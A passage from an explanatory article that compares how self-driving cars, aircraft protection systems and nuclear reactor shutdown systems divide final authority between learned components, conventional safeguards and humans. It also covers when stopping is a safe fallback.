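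In 2026, the commission proposed a new rule, Part 57, for microreactors, which are small reactors that could power a remote town or a military base. Grosvenor and colleagues report that the rule anticipates autonomous operation. An autonomous reactor can use conventional controllers, as a lift does, instead of learned ones, and the question of who may override them would arise either way. But without operators on site, the automatic protection would have to handle problems that people handle today.

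### Why the last word goes to different parts

These systems give the final decision to very different parts:

| System | Learned part | Conventional part | Last word | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Mercedes-Benz CLA | End-to-end driver, probably much of the fallback's perception | Rule-based guardrails | Human driver | Driver takes over, or the car stops |
| Mobileye | Most of the perception | RSS distance rules | Guardian, within the RSS rules | Fallback system keeps driving |
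| Waymo | Driver and part of the check | Physical and legal limits | Validation layer | A stop, at the roadside if possible |
| Auto GCAS | None | Terrain map and recovery manoeuvre | Auto GCAS, unless the pilot overrides it | Level or climbing flight |
| X-62A | Pilot | Standard flight controls | Safety pilots | Safety pilots fly |
| Reactor shutdown | None | Instruments, limits and control rods | Shutdown system | Reaction stopped and fuel cooled |

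Much of the difference comes from whether stopping is safe. A taxi on a quiet street can stop almost anywhere. A reactor can stop too, but it continues to produce heat. One with a thermal output of 3,000 MW still gives off about 200 MW just after the rods drop, and about 40 MW an hour later. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down as designed after the earthquake, but the tsunami destroyed the power supply for their cooling. The conventional part therefore has to keep the reactor safe for days after shutdown. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its protection must be able to fly it. Auto GCAS can do this only because it needs to climb for just a few seconds before it returns control to the pilot.

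A person can be the final safeguard only if harm develops slowly enough for them to intervene. An airline crew taxiing at walking pace has time to disconnect a system that is steering badly. A robotaxi may have two or three seconds, which is too little for a remote operator to notice a danger and act. Waymo says the large models it uses to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane, are also too slow for real-time control. They can therefore suggest a different route but cannot serve as an emergency check.

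The division of work also depends on whether a conventional system already does the job. A stored map is enough to protect a pilot from mountains, because they don't move, and a pressure gauge can provide all the data a reactor's shutdown system needs. No map shows where pedestrians will be, so carmakers need learned perception both in the system being checked and in the one that checks it. Waymo's validation layer differs from a reactor's shutdown system more because of the task than because of how careful the engineers are.

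Freeway driving combines all of these difficulties. With the faster shuttle's braking figures, a car at 65 mph (29 m/s) needs 79 m and about five seconds to stop, compared with 13 m at 25 mph. A stationary car on a freeway is also a hazard to everyone behind it. No conventional program reliably recognises a closure from cones and parked patrol cars. A conventional rule could still keep the cars off any stretch the road authority has listed as closed, but it would not help when the police stop traffic before anyone updates the list.
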